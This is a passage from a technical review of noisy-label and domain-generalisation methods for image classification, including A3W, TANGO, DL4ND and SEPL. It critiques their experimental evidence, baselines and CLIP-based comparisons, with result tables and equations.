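Dai and colleagues discuss Co-teaching, MentorNet and DivideMix but do not test any of them. All their baselines are domain generalisation methods, and none was designed to handle wrong labels. The experiments therefore do not show that similarity to a text anchor is a better guide to label quality than an ordinary loss. None of the five datasets has a labelled spurious feature, so the results cannot show whether A3W reduces reliance on such features.

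The most damaging omission is CLIP itself, which can classify an image without any training on the benchmark by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names. This is called zero-shot classification, and wrong training labels cannot affect it. Lyou and colleagues list zero-shot scores for a mid-sized version of CLIP.

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3W, 10% noise | 85.2% | 78.5% | 68.2% |
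| A3W, 25% noise | 82.1% | 76.1% | 65.2% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.1% | 82.4% | 82.3% |

This is an unfair comparison of training methods because CLIP is a different network, trained on 400 million captioned images. But A3W already needs CLIP's text encoder, so anyone who can train A3W can usually run CLIP's image encoder too. On these datasets, they would get better results by using CLIP alone and ignoring the noisy labels.

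A3W would make more sense where the final model has to be a ResNet-50, or where zero-shot CLIP classifies poorly, as it does on TerraIncognita. It scores only 34.4% on that benchmark's camera-trap pictures, while a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with the original labels reaches 57.3%. TerraIncognita would have been an especially useful test of A3W, but SVIRO replaced it.

### Random anchors and asymmetric noise

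The website of Lehong Wang, one of the paper's authors, has a copy of the later manuscript marked as under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The manuscript contains two new experiments.

In one of them, Dai and colleagues replaced the text anchors with random vectors or shuffled them among the classes. The table shows how many points accuracy fell after each change, and how many it fell when the anchors were removed.

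| Change to A3W | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Shuffled anchors | 4.9 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 32.4 |
| Random anchors | 8.6 | 28.6 | 8.2 | 33.5 |

Comparing text anchors with random ones greatly exaggerates the value of text, because random anchors are much worse than none. With random anchors, A3W's accuracy on VLCS was 47.5%, 24 points below ERM. A network with no anchors did almost as well as the full method. Dai and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the anchors is important, because without it the network "lacks a reliable external reference", but a network with no anchors also lacks such a reference.

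A3W's pattern across datasets is also strange. Random anchors did the least damage on OfficeHome, which has the most classes, and far more on VLCS and SVIRO, which have only five and seven classes. In Lyou and colleagues' tests, random anchors did the most harm when there were many classes. A3W's separate projections should let random anchors work as well as text, so the collapse probably comes from some detail of its training.

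In Lyou and colleagues' own tests, the effect of the anchors depended on the loss. When they trained features to minimise the squared distance to fixed anchors, OfficeHome accuracy was 68.4% with CLIP's anchors and 11.9% with random ones. With a contrastive loss, which also pushes features away from the anchors of other classes, accuracy was 73.4% with either kind.

The other new experiment used asymmetric noise on PACS, with Mixup as the only baseline.

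| Method | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 94.8% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| A3W | 96.5% | 93.3% | 90.3% |

A3W led by more than 11 points at the two higher levels of asymmetric noise, which is closer to human mistakes because it confuses similar classes. Until someone repeats the experiment, though, this is weak evidence that A3W copes with realistic errors, because the scores don't fit the other results. Mixup and A3W both scored about 11 points lower with 10% symmetric noise (83.6% and 85.2%) than with 10% asymmetric noise, which is usually no easier. Even ERM with the original PACS labels reached only 85.7% in DomainBed. The asymmetric experiment must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in which domains were held out. It is also hard to explain why Mixup's score fell by 15 points between 10% and 20% noise, then by only one point at the next level.

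### Do descriptive class names explain the SVIRO gain?

A3W gained most on SVIRO, and Dai and colleagues argue that the dataset's more descriptive class names gave it better guidance. SVIRO's classes have names such as "infant car seat" and "child in convertible car seat", while most classes in the other datasets have one-word names.

The ablation only slightly supports this explanation. Removing the anchors lowered A3W's score more on SVIRO than on any other dataset, but the drop was 2.2 points out of a gain of 16.0. A3W keeps the other 13.8 points without the anchors, so the names can hardly account for that part of the gain.

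The baselines on SVIRO also look unreliable. URM's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.6% when the noise increased from 10% to 25%, and IRM's score at 25% noise has a reported uncertainty of 14.7 points. SVIRO, which consists of synthetic car interiors, also differs from the other datasets in much more than its class names. Unstable training may better explain the large gain, because it would give weight averaging more to correct.

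Lyou and colleagues found no average benefit from richer descriptions. Descriptions based on word meanings and categories raised accuracy on VLCS from 81.7% to 83.3% but lowered it on TerraIncognita from 59.9% to 54.9%. To test the SVIRO claim directly, Dai and colleagues would have had to keep the same images and shorten the class names, which they did not do.

### Using text to check labels

Other methods use CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder. *TANGO*, for example, encodes many descriptions of each class as anchors and classifies an image by a weighted vote among them. This classifier has no trainable parameters of its own, so it cannot memorise wrong labels, but fine-tuning can still change CLIP's image encoder.

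TANGO also checks every training label before each pass through the data. Part of the check uses the image's nearest neighbours. If $\tilde{\mathbf y}_j$ is a vector with a 1 for neighbour $j$'s given label and zeros elsewhere, the scores for image $i$ are

$$\mathbf s_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\frac{\tilde{\mathbf y}_j}{\boldsymbol\pi}$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ contains the neighbours and $\boldsymbol\pi$ holds the number of training images with each label. The division is done class by class, so a common class does not win the vote just because it is common. TANGO scales the scores to sum to 1 and combines them with a signal from the text anchors. The anchors can help when neighbours share the same mistake, which was the situation that defeated neighbour voting in Jo and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

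The supplement to *TANGO* reports how well this works on CIFAR-100N, the version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors. Precision is the share of selected labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the method selects. SSR uses only visual neighbours. DeFT comes from *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024).

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
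| Small-loss rule | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| SSR | 86.9% | 96.7% |
| DeFT | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| TANGO | 89.0% | 96.4% |

TANGO reduces the share of wrong labels from about 40% in the full set to 11% in the selected set. SSR reduces it to 13% without text, so text makes a fairly small difference here. The supplement lists F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 94.4 for TANGO and 91.6 for SSR. But TANGO's listed precision and recall give an F1 score of 92.5, so its lead is about one point instead of three.

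The advantage is larger when TANGO replaces labels than when it selects them. Its new labels were correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for LSL, an earlier method based on visual neighbours.

A third-party summary of *TANGO* gives ablation figures from the main paper that suggest where the final gain comes from. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy was 82.0% with an ordinary linear classifier and a label check based only on visual neighbours. Replacing the classifier with the text anchors raised it to 83.5%, and adding text to the label check raised it to 83.8%. If these figures are right, text was more useful for making predictions than for finding wrong labels.

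Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by learning a few vectors that accompany each class name in the text input. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, had already found that the fixed class names made training more robust by reducing the gradients from mislabelled examples, and that CLIP's pretrained knowledge of images and text also helped. A3W has neither protection, because it trains an ordinary classifier on features that CLIP did not produce.

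More recent methods try not to rely too heavily on any one signal. *Screening, Rectifying, and Re-Screening* (2025) uses general and detailed prompts to sort examples into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups, then corrects the labels in the last two. In *Mitigating Endogenous Confirmation Bias in Noisy Label Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Ning and Chen (2026) object that existing methods rely blindly on CLIP's pretrained knowledge. If CLIP misclassifies a dog as a wolf, these methods will reject the correct label "dog", and training on that decision reinforces the mistake. Their method reduces this reliance, and they report an average accuracy gain of 3.08% under heavy noise.

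These results provide little evidence about performance on unseen domains. TANGO's six datasets are CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100N, WebVision, Food-101N and ANIMAL-10N, and none holds out a domain as PACS does. The closest test trains models on WebVision's web images and evaluates them on ImageNet's validation set, a mild shift between two collections of photographs. Lyou and colleagues tested on unseen domains, but without adding label noise. Among the text-guided methods described here, only A3W has reported results for both problems at once.

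### CLIP's own associations

CLIP can also introduce errors that are not in the labels. Lyou and colleagues found that its text vectors reflect visual resemblance. Among the OfficeHome classes, "kettle" and "bucket" are closest to "helmet", and "pen" and "knives" are closest to "fork". MiniLM, a language encoder trained without images, puts "backpack" and "glasses" closest to "helmet". People tend to confuse classes that look alike, so CLIP's anchors may be worst at separating correct labels from wrong ones where human errors are most common.

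When Lyou and colleagues added CLIP's image vectors as a second training target, accuracy on unseen domains fell steadily as the share of image guidance rose. This suggests that some of the domain information in those vectors did harm. Such information is not necessarily a spurious association, since an encoder can register that a picture is a sketch without using that to predict the class.

Removing visual context also causes some errors. Lyou and colleagues compared their text-only method on OfficeHome with VL2V, which learns from both of CLIP's encoders. Overall, the text-only method was right on 13.4% of the images where VL2V was wrong, and wrong on 7.1% where VL2V was right. Many of the images that only VL2V got right showed ambiguous objects that the surroundings would have helped to identify, such as an oven that the text-only method took for a printer.

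These tests show that CLIP's knowledge is biased, but none measured its accuracy on groups such as waterbirds on land. They therefore do not show how often CLIP would rely on a misleading background rather than the object.

### Have the pretrained networks seen the test data?

Zero-shot CLIP's results are less impressive if its training data included the benchmarks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, checked 35 datasets for overlap with the training data and found none in nine of them. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. The largest, 21.5% on Country211, raised accuracy by only 0.2%.

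*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) disputes this analysis because the analysis assumes that duplicated images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. The CLIP paper acknowledges that they can differ, and on one video dataset accuracy was 20% lower on the duplicates. The 2024 study examined YFCC100M, a public part of CLIP's training data, and concluded that similar images in the training set had helped CLIP on tests of natural distribution shift. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) points out that outside researchers cannot fully check the training set because the full set is not public. It also notes that CLIP's developers found a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 that improved CLIP's accuracy. This matters for TANGO because two of its six datasets use CIFAR-100 images.

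Exact duplicates are only part of the problem for domain generalisation, because other pictures in the same style can also make a held-out domain familiar. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found many sketches and clip-art images in CC12M, a public set of captioned web images. In one experiment, replacing the DomainNet sketches in the training data with sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes raised accuracy on sketches of the test classes from 28.1% to 36.9%. Sketches of unrelated objects can therefore help a model recognise new sketches, and a search for duplicates would not detect them.

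A3W is less exposed to this problem because its image network was trained on ImageNet instead. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared ResNet-50 models trained only on ImageNet's natural images with models trained on random ImageNet samples of similar size, and found no significant difference in performance. ImageNet therefore seems to contain few sketches or drawings that would help on such tests. This makes the sketches and cartoons in PACS much closer to a new domain for A3W than for CLIP, and CLIP's lead of 14 points at 25% noise partly reflects similar images in its training data.

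## 2025 and 2026: Telling label noise from domain shift by comparing across domains

A3W and loss-based weighting can both give a correctly labelled but unusual image the same low weight as a mislabelled one. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in a paper at ICLR 2026. Noisy-label methods treat an image unlike the rest of its class as probably mislabelled, but when the data come from several domains, the image may just belong to a harder one. Their method, DL4ND ("domain labels for noise detection"), compares each doubtful image with images from other domains.

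### Overlapping distances on rotated digits

Wang and colleagues first examined RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees, with each angle as a domain. They applied 30% pair noise to every digit except 2 and 8, so about 24% of all labels were wrong. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and measured the cosine distance between the average features of different groups.

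Before training, the average 9 was closer to a 4 at the same angle (0.01) than to a 9 at another angle (0.03). Training reversed this order, with a distance of 0.20 between the two digits and 0.12 between angles. But some individual 4s were still closer to the 9s than some 9s from another angle were, so a threshold loose enough to accept all the 9s would also accept some 4s.

The images in the overlap matter for learning, so discarding them all as a precaution would remove useful examples. Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on its support vectors, which are the examples closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. More than 20% of the support vectors lay in the overlap.

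Discarding them could make the classifier worse, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose all fours are at position 0, upright nines at 3 and rotated nines at 1. The widest-margin boundary is at 0.5. Without the rotated nines it moves to 1.5, and the classifier gets every rotated nine wrong. The 20% figure may overstate this danger. If the support vector machine learned from the noisy labels, many of its support vectors would be mislabelled images, and discarding those would help.

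### Wrong labels already in the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also inspected the images in VLCS and counted a label as noise if it did not match the picture. The table adds up their counts for each domain.

| VLCS domain | Images | Labels counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% |

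About a third of the images in VLCS have doubtful labels before anyone injects noise. Many of these labels are incomplete rather than false. In LabelMe, for example, 924 of the 1,238 "person" images have doubtful labels, and most of those 924 also show cars, often in street scenes with tiny human figures. Either label would be reasonable, but VLCS allows only one per image. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of noise in PACS.

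Their other main dataset, CHAMMI-CP, contains 75,895 microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which treatment the cells received. The domains are experimental plates, which differ for technical reasons. Cells that do not respond to a drug look like untreated cells, so over half the labels for weak treatments may be misleading.

The noise level varies between domains in both datasets, whereas the experiments with injected noise in earlier sections used the same level in every domain. In VLCS it ranges from almost zero to 60%, which is a difficult case for penalties that compare risks between domains. V-REx scored 84.4% on unseen VLCS domains, compared with 84.6% for ERM.

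The scores are hard to reconcile with the noise counts. If the labels counted as wrong were also wrong in the test data, a model that always recognised the true class would average only about 71% over the four unseen domains. Either many of these labels are predictable from the image, or the test data were cleaner than the full dataset.

### How a noisy-label method can favour one domain

UNICON, a 2022 method for noisy labels, trains two networks and measures how far their predictions are from each image's given label. It treats the images whose labels are closest to the predictions as clean, taking the same number from each class but without balancing across domains. It gives the remaining images new labels.

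On VLCS, UNICON took most of its "clean" images from LabelMe and treated most of SUN09 as noise. By the counts above, LabelMe has the highest share of wrong labels, so UNICON seems to have favoured a domain that was easy to fit rather than one with reliable labels. Treating a hard domain as noise and relabelling it can introduce new errors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether balancing the domains would solve the problem. They started from a strong combination of two domain-generalisation methods, SAGM and SWAD. SAGM looks for parameters where the loss stays low when they change slightly, and SWAD averages weights with a similar aim. The last column for each dataset is the mean of in-domain (ID) and out-of-domain (OOD) accuracy.

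| Method | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | VLCS, mean | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGM + SWAD | 91.4% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 78.3% | 41.5% | 59.9% |
| with UNICON | 87.8% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 59.3% |
| with UNICON, balanced by domain | 89.3% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| with DL4ND | 91.9% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 76.6% | 47.3% | 61.9% |

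Adding UNICON lowered performance on unseen VLCS domains by almost 5 points. Balancing recovered most of the loss, but the result was still worse than using no noisy-label method. On the cell images, balanced UNICON improved on SAGM and SWAD and came within 0.3 points of DL4ND's mean. The table gives no margins of error, so that gap is too small to rank the two methods.

Treating domains equally is not ideal either when their noise levels differ. Balanced UNICON relabels the same share of each domain. If that share were 20%, it would relabel about 280 images in Caltech101, where only one label is wrong, and leave at least two thirds of LabelMe's wrong labels in place.

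A test on the VLCS class "person" supports the same conclusion. With Caltech101 held out, UNICON did best when it selected only 20% of the images as clean. This selection drew disproportionately from VOC2007, where only 4% of the "person" labels are noisy. Larger selections were better balanced but contained more wrong labels, and accuracy fell.

### How DL4ND relabels an image

DL4ND interrupts the training of an ordinary domain-generalisation method to repair the labels:

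1. Train the model for a short warm-up period, until it has learned the general patterns but has not memorised many wrong labels.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. The images in the low-loss cluster keep their labels.
3. For every class $c$ and domain $k$, compute the average $\mu_{c,k}$ of the features of the low-loss images.
4. Compare each high-loss image with the averages from the other domains, and give it the label of the closest class.
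5. Resume training with the new labels.

For an image $x_i$ from domain $e_i$, with $m$ training domains and the cosine distance $d$, the new label is

$$\hat y_i=\arg\min_c\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq e_i}d\left(\Phi(x_i),\mu_{c,k}\right)$$

The method therefore uses the loss only to choose which labels to check. A rough sketch of a dog may have a high loss, in which case the small-loss rule alone would discard it. Here, the sketch keeps its label if it is closer to the dogs in photographs and paintings than to any other class in those domains.

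The sketch's style may put it far from every photograph, but the nearest class stays the same, because a style component that the photographs lack lowers the sketch's cosine similarity with every class by the same factor.

On RotatedMNIST, DL4ND raised the share of correct training labels from 75.7% to 98.1%. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 98.1% on the training angles and from 87.9% to 97.8% on an unseen angle. When Wang and colleagues computed the group averages from only low-loss images, the distances no longer overlapped.

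The paper supports the method with a theorem that an image is always closer to its own class in other domains than to a different class there. The theorem rests on the assumption that each image is closer to the average of its class than to the average of its domain, but this assumption does not imply the theorem. For example, fours and nines could all be far from the average of the ten digits while some nines are closer to the average four than to the average nine. The theorem therefore assumes that classes are well separated, which is most doubtful for classes that are easily confused.

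DL4ND's effect on accuracy also depends on the length of the warm-up. In a test on PACS with SAGM, accuracy on unseen domains was 85.3% without DL4ND, 84.9% with a warm-up of 300 steps, 88.8% with 600 and 88.6% with 1,000. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, a warm-up of 1,200 steps improved accuracy by 2.9 points, but 1,000 or 1,500 steps improved it by less than one point.

### When a shared background still misleads

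Comparing an image with others from its own domain can make a wrong label look correct if the background fits that label. Suppose a photograph of a cat on a lawn is mislabelled "dog" in a domain where most dogs are photographed on lawns. The animal contributes $-a$ to the image's features because it is a cat, and the lawn contributes $b$ because it suggests a dog.

In domain $k$, let the average dog have the features $(a,b_k)$ and the average cat $(-a,-b_k)$. The number $b_k$ measures how strongly the background goes with the class in that domain. The two averages have the same length, so the cosine depends only on the products

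$$(-a,b)\cdot(a,b_k)=-(a^2-bb_k),\qquad(-a,b)\cdot(-a,-b_k)=a^2-bb_k$$

The image is closer to the cats, and DL4ND corrects the label, exactly when

$$a^2>b\,b_k$$

With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the values used for the bird photographs, $b_k$ is close to 2 for a comparison within the same domain, so the condition fails and the wrong label stays. Sketches often have no background, so $b_k$ is near 0 and a comparison with them gives the right answer. At these values, the background must be less than a quarter as informative in the other domain as in the photographs for the comparison to correct the label.

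The same condition protects correctly labelled minority examples. A dog on a sofa, where most of the cats are, keeps its label if $a^2>bb_k$. This is an advantage over both earlier rules for high losses.

The comparison fails when the background is misleading in the same way in every domain. If 95% of waterbirds in the paintings were also on water, adding the paintings to the 1,000 photographs of the running example would barely help. The comparison also fails if the warm-up has taught the network only the background, because $a$ is then close to 0. It needs at least two training domains, which Waterbirds and CelebA do not have in their usual form.

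Comparing domains is also harder when the same wrong labels recur in all of them. Cells that do not respond to a drug look untreated on every plate, so the averages from other plates may contain the same mistake. Averages can also be unreliable for small groups. The SUN09 domain of VLCS has only 31 images labelled "dog", and Wang and colleagues counted 25 of those labels as noisy, so the average for that group depends on a few usable images.

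None of Wang and colleagues' datasets has a labelled spurious feature, so their results cannot show whether DL4ND reduces reliance on misleading backgrounds.

### Results with natural noise

Noisy-label methods handle a suspicious label in different ways. ELR does not change the labels or remove any images. It keeps a running average of the model's earlier predictions for each image and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with them:

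$$t_i\leftarrow\beta t_i+(1-\beta)p_i,\qquad \ell_i^{\mathrm{ELR}}=\ell_i+\lambda\log\left(1-p_i\cdot t_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $t_i$ the running average and $\lambda$ the strength of the added term. If the model learned the true class early on, this term counteracts the pull of the wrong label. PLM estimates how often one class receives the label of another, using cropped parts of each image, and corrects the loss accordingly. DISC sorts images by whether the model is consistently confident about differently augmented copies, and treats the groups differently.

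The table shows these methods without any domain-generalisation method.

| Method | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 42.5% |
| ELR | 90.3% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| PLM | 87.9% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 44.4% |
| DISC | 88.7% | 82.5% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| UNICON | 89.9% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 42.0% |
| DL4ND | 90.5% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 46.0% |

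On VLCS, all four older methods did worse than ERM on unseen domains, although three of them did better on the training domains. This would be expected if they wrongly treated images from hard domains as noise. DL4ND improved both scores. On CHAMMI-CP, it gained 3.5 points on unseen plates but lost 2.5 on the training plates. In the paper's table, DL4ND and ELR each raised the mean score there on their own, ELR by 0.1 points less, although Wang and colleagues write that only DL4ND did.

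Domain-generalisation methods that do not try to find wrong labels also did well on VLCS. SWAD reached 86.2% on unseen domains, ERM++ 86.6% and SAGM 87.2%. Their gains were less reliable on the cell images, where SAGM fell below ERM on unseen plates. MIRO, which keeps a model close to its pretrained features, gained 4.1 points on unseen plates and lost 11.6 on the training plates.

Wang and colleagues added DL4ND to seven such methods and combinations. Accuracy on unseen VLCS domains rose with all seven, by 0.7 to 4.3 points. On unseen plates it rose with six, by up to 5.8 points, and fell by 0.3 points with ERM++. This consistency is better evidence for DL4ND than its single best score.

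That best score came from adding DL4ND to ERM++ on VLCS, which raised the mean from 88.7% to 92.2%. The other six combinations had means between 88.2% and 90.3%. SWAD with ELR, which never relabels images, reached 90.0%, nearly as good as most versions of DL4ND. ELR's effect also depended on the method it was combined with, since adding it to ERM++ lowered the mean by 1.1 points.

On PACS with its original labels, DL4ND improved SAGM's accuracy on unseen domains from 85.3% to 88.8%. With ERM++ the gain was smaller, from 89.2% to 90.1%, and in-domain accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

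### Results with injected noise

For asymmetric noise, Wang and colleagues chose by hand which classes to confuse, such as knives labelled "fork" and bobcats labelled "coyote". Some of the choices are less natural, as in DomainNet, where images from dozens of classes are mislabelled as the same class.

| Dataset and noise level | Base method | ID, alone | ID, with DL4ND | OOD, alone | OOD, with DL4ND |
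|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, 20% | SAGM | 76.7% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| OfficeHome, 20% | ERM++ | 78.5% | 76.6% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| OfficeHome, 40% | SAGM | 62.0% | 69.3% | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| OfficeHome, 40% | ERM++ | 63.1% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| TerraIncognita, 20% | SAGM | 78.2% | 77.1% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| TerraIncognita, 20% | ERM++ | 75.9% | 73.0% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| TerraIncognita, 40% | SAGM | 56.4% | 58.7% | 30.9% | 32.8% |
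| TerraIncognita, 40% | ERM++ | 56.1% | 57.0% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| DomainNet, 40% | SAGM | 43.6% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 35.6% |
| DomainNet, 40% | ERM++ | 42.4% | 51.1% | 28.9% | 36.2% |

DL4ND raised accuracy on unseen domains in nine of the ten rows. It lowered in-domain accuracy in four, and on TerraIncognita at 20% noise it lowered both accuracies for ERM++. Relabelling always risks changing correct labels, and the risk is harder to justify when fewer labels are wrong.

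Under 60% symmetric noise on OfficeHome, the gains on unseen domains were larger, at 9 to 12 points for three base methods, while in-domain accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. Symmetric errors are spread over the other 64 classes, so they are less likely than asymmetric ones to distort any one class average.

On their own, the base methods offered little protection against label noise. ERM++ beat ERM on unseen OfficeHome domains by 6.1 points without noise and by 5.7 points at 40% asymmetric noise. On TerraIncognita, SAGM and ERM++ beat ERM with clean labels but trailed it by about 3 points at 40% noise. Weight averaging and searching for flat regions of the loss can improve generalisation, but in these tests they did not make the models more resistant to asymmetric noise.

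### Relabelling, removal and the choice of comparison

To see which parts of DL4ND mattered, Wang and colleagues changed one at a time. They removed high-loss images instead of relabelling them, compared images only within their own domain, or computed the class averages from all images instead of only the low-loss ones.

| Version | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
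| SAGM + SWAD, full DL4ND | 91.9% | 88.6% | 76.6% | 47.3% |
| removal | 88.5% | 87.2% | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| same-domain comparison | 88.6% | 87.8% | 68.5% | 49.0% |
| averages from all images | 88.2% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 45.8% |
| ERM++, full DL4ND | 95.3% | 89.0% | 72.9% | 44.3% |
| removal | 89.5% | 88.8% | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| same-domain comparison | 89.5% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 47.3% |
| averages from all images | 93.5% | 87.7% | 68.9% | 43.4% |

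Relabelling clearly beat removal on the training domains, by up to 5.8 points. On unseen domains, the difference ranged from 1.4 points in favour of relabelling to 1.1 points against it. A simple filter may therefore do almost as well if only unseen domains matter.

Cross-domain comparison helped on unseen VLCS domains by 0.8 and 1.4 points, but on unseen plates it did worse than same-domain comparison by 1.7 and 3.0 points. Its largest gains were in in-domain accuracy, which rose by 3 to 8 points. The plates may differ too little for the comparison to add much, and the same unresponsive cells occur on all of them, but neither reason explains why in-domain accuracy improved so much.

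The precision of the new labels is more direct evidence. On TerraIncognita with 40% noise, 74.3% of the new labels were correct when samples were compared across domains, and 64.3% when they were compared within the same domain. Other domains helped identify the true class, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, though about a quarter of the new labels were still wrong.

### Combining predictions from several layers

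In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (December 2025), Lu and Wang proposed SEPL, a method that leaves the trained network unchanged. They had found that the early layers of a ResNet-50 fitted fewer wrong labels than the later ones but were worse at recognising the classes. SEPL trains a small classifier on the features at each of six depths and combines these six predictions with the network's own.

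A plain average would give the weak early layers too much influence, so SEPL uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm. Its authors designed it in 1979 to combine the judgements of people with different error rates. Here it treats the seven predictors as the judges and estimates a table $\pi_j(c,c')$ for each, the probability that predictor $j$ answers $c'$ when the true class is $c$. Let $p_{ijc'}$ be the probability that predictor $j$ gives to class $c'$ for image $i$, and $q_{ic}$ the current estimate that its true class is $c$. The algorithm alternates between

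$$q_{ic}\propto\prod_{j}\prod_{c'}\pi_j(c,c')^{p_{ijc'}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_j(c,c')=\frac{\sum_iq_{ic}\,p_{ijc'}}{\sum_iq_{ic}}$$

until the estimates settle. The combined predictions then determine which training labels to trust. SEPL keeps the labels of images with low entropy and treats the rest as unlabelled. It trains the small classifiers on both sets with MixMatch, a method for partly labelled data, and repeats the process.

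This filter checks whether the prediction is confident, not whether it agrees with the given label. If the network confidently predicts "horse" for a photograph wrongly labelled "dog", the filter keeps the wrong label. With the entropies calculated earlier for the bird photographs, SEPL would remove the labels from all 50 minority images before removing any from the 95 mislabelled majority images. DENEB used the same signal in the opposite way, to give uncertain images more influence.

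Lu and Wang randomly flipped 25% of the labels and built SEPL on top of ERM++. They used three standard benchmarks, skin images split into domains by age group, and CT scans of organs split by the three viewing directions. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM++ | SEPL on ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.7% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
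| OfficeHome | 60.7% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Skin images | 65.9% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Organ scans | 69.3% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

SEPL improved on ERM++ by 1.1 to 2.7 points. On PACS and OfficeHome, most of the total gain over ERM came from ERM++.

In an ablation on PACS with plain ERM as the base, averaging the predictions lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.8%. Dawid–Skene raised it to 80.1% without filtering labels, and the full method reached 81.0%. Handling the noisy labels therefore added about one point, less than the typical variation between runs.

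Most of the benefit came from how SEPL combined predictions at test time. The published algorithm estimates each predictor's error rates from its predictions for the images being labelled. At test time, those images come from the unseen domain. The method therefore needs no test labels, but it needs a batch of test images, which domain generalisation normally assumes are not available in advance. Lu and Wang also adapted some settings to the held-out domain. They used fewer layers for one CT view because ordinary accuracy there was below 60%, and a plain average for one age group because its classes were unbalanced.

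Dawid–Skene also assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true class. This is unlikely to hold when the classifiers share a network and learn from the same wrong labels. If labels are flipped at random, their errors may still vary, but the algorithm cannot detect a systematic mistake that affects all seven.

Lu and Wang also justify their method by arguing that label noise makes spurious features more prominent in deep layers. As evidence, they present heat maps in which a network trained on noisy labels attends more to a dog's body than a network trained on clean labels does. A dog's body is hardly a spurious feature, and a few heat maps do not measure how much a model relies on spurious features.

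### No direct comparison with A3W

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and Wang compared their method with A3W or with each other's, so the reported scores allow only a rough comparison. In Lu and Wang's experiments at 25% noise, ERM++ scored 82.4% on PACS, 77.6% on VLCS and 66.3% on OfficeHome. These scores are slightly higher than A3W's (82.1%, 76.1% and 65.2%), although ERM++ uses neither text nor example weights.

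This fits the suspicion that weight averaging accounts for much of A3W's gain. But Lu and Wang's ERM scored 2 to 6 points higher than the ERM in A3W's comparison, so their experiments were easier or better tuned. A3W gained more over its own ERM baseline on all three datasets. To tell which method is better, both would have to be run with the same code and the same wrong labels.

The claims to be first are also hard to reconcile. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call DL4ND the first direct method for handling noisy labels and new domains together. Lu and Wang mention a 2024 method for this combination, SAGA, which detects machine faults. They also write that nobody had tried to make existing domain-generalisation methods work again under noise, but DL4ND does this.

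### Unknown classes and other tasks

In open-set domain generalisation, the model must also recognise when a test image belongs to none of the training classes. Peng, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this task with noisy labels in *EReLiFM*. Their earlier method, HyProMeta, compared images with a representative vector for each class and replaced doubtful labels with that of the nearest class. They found this method sensitive to outliers and poor features.

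EReLiFM instead records each image's loss at every epoch, using a loss that also reflects the model's uncertainty. It groups these histories separately for each domain and class, then uses a two-component mixture model to split the groups into clean and noisy. This compares a sketch first with other sketches of its class, which should make the method less likely to mistake a whole hard domain for noise. DL4ND, by contrast, looks for evidence outside the image's own domain.

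The method also trains a generator on the clean images to learn how images of one class differ between domains and how classes differ within a domain. It then adds these differences to existing images to create new training examples. Because the split between clean and noisy images is imperfect, the method uses both the given label and the model's own prediction for images in the noisy set. Peng and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on PACS, TerraIncognita and a set of digit images.

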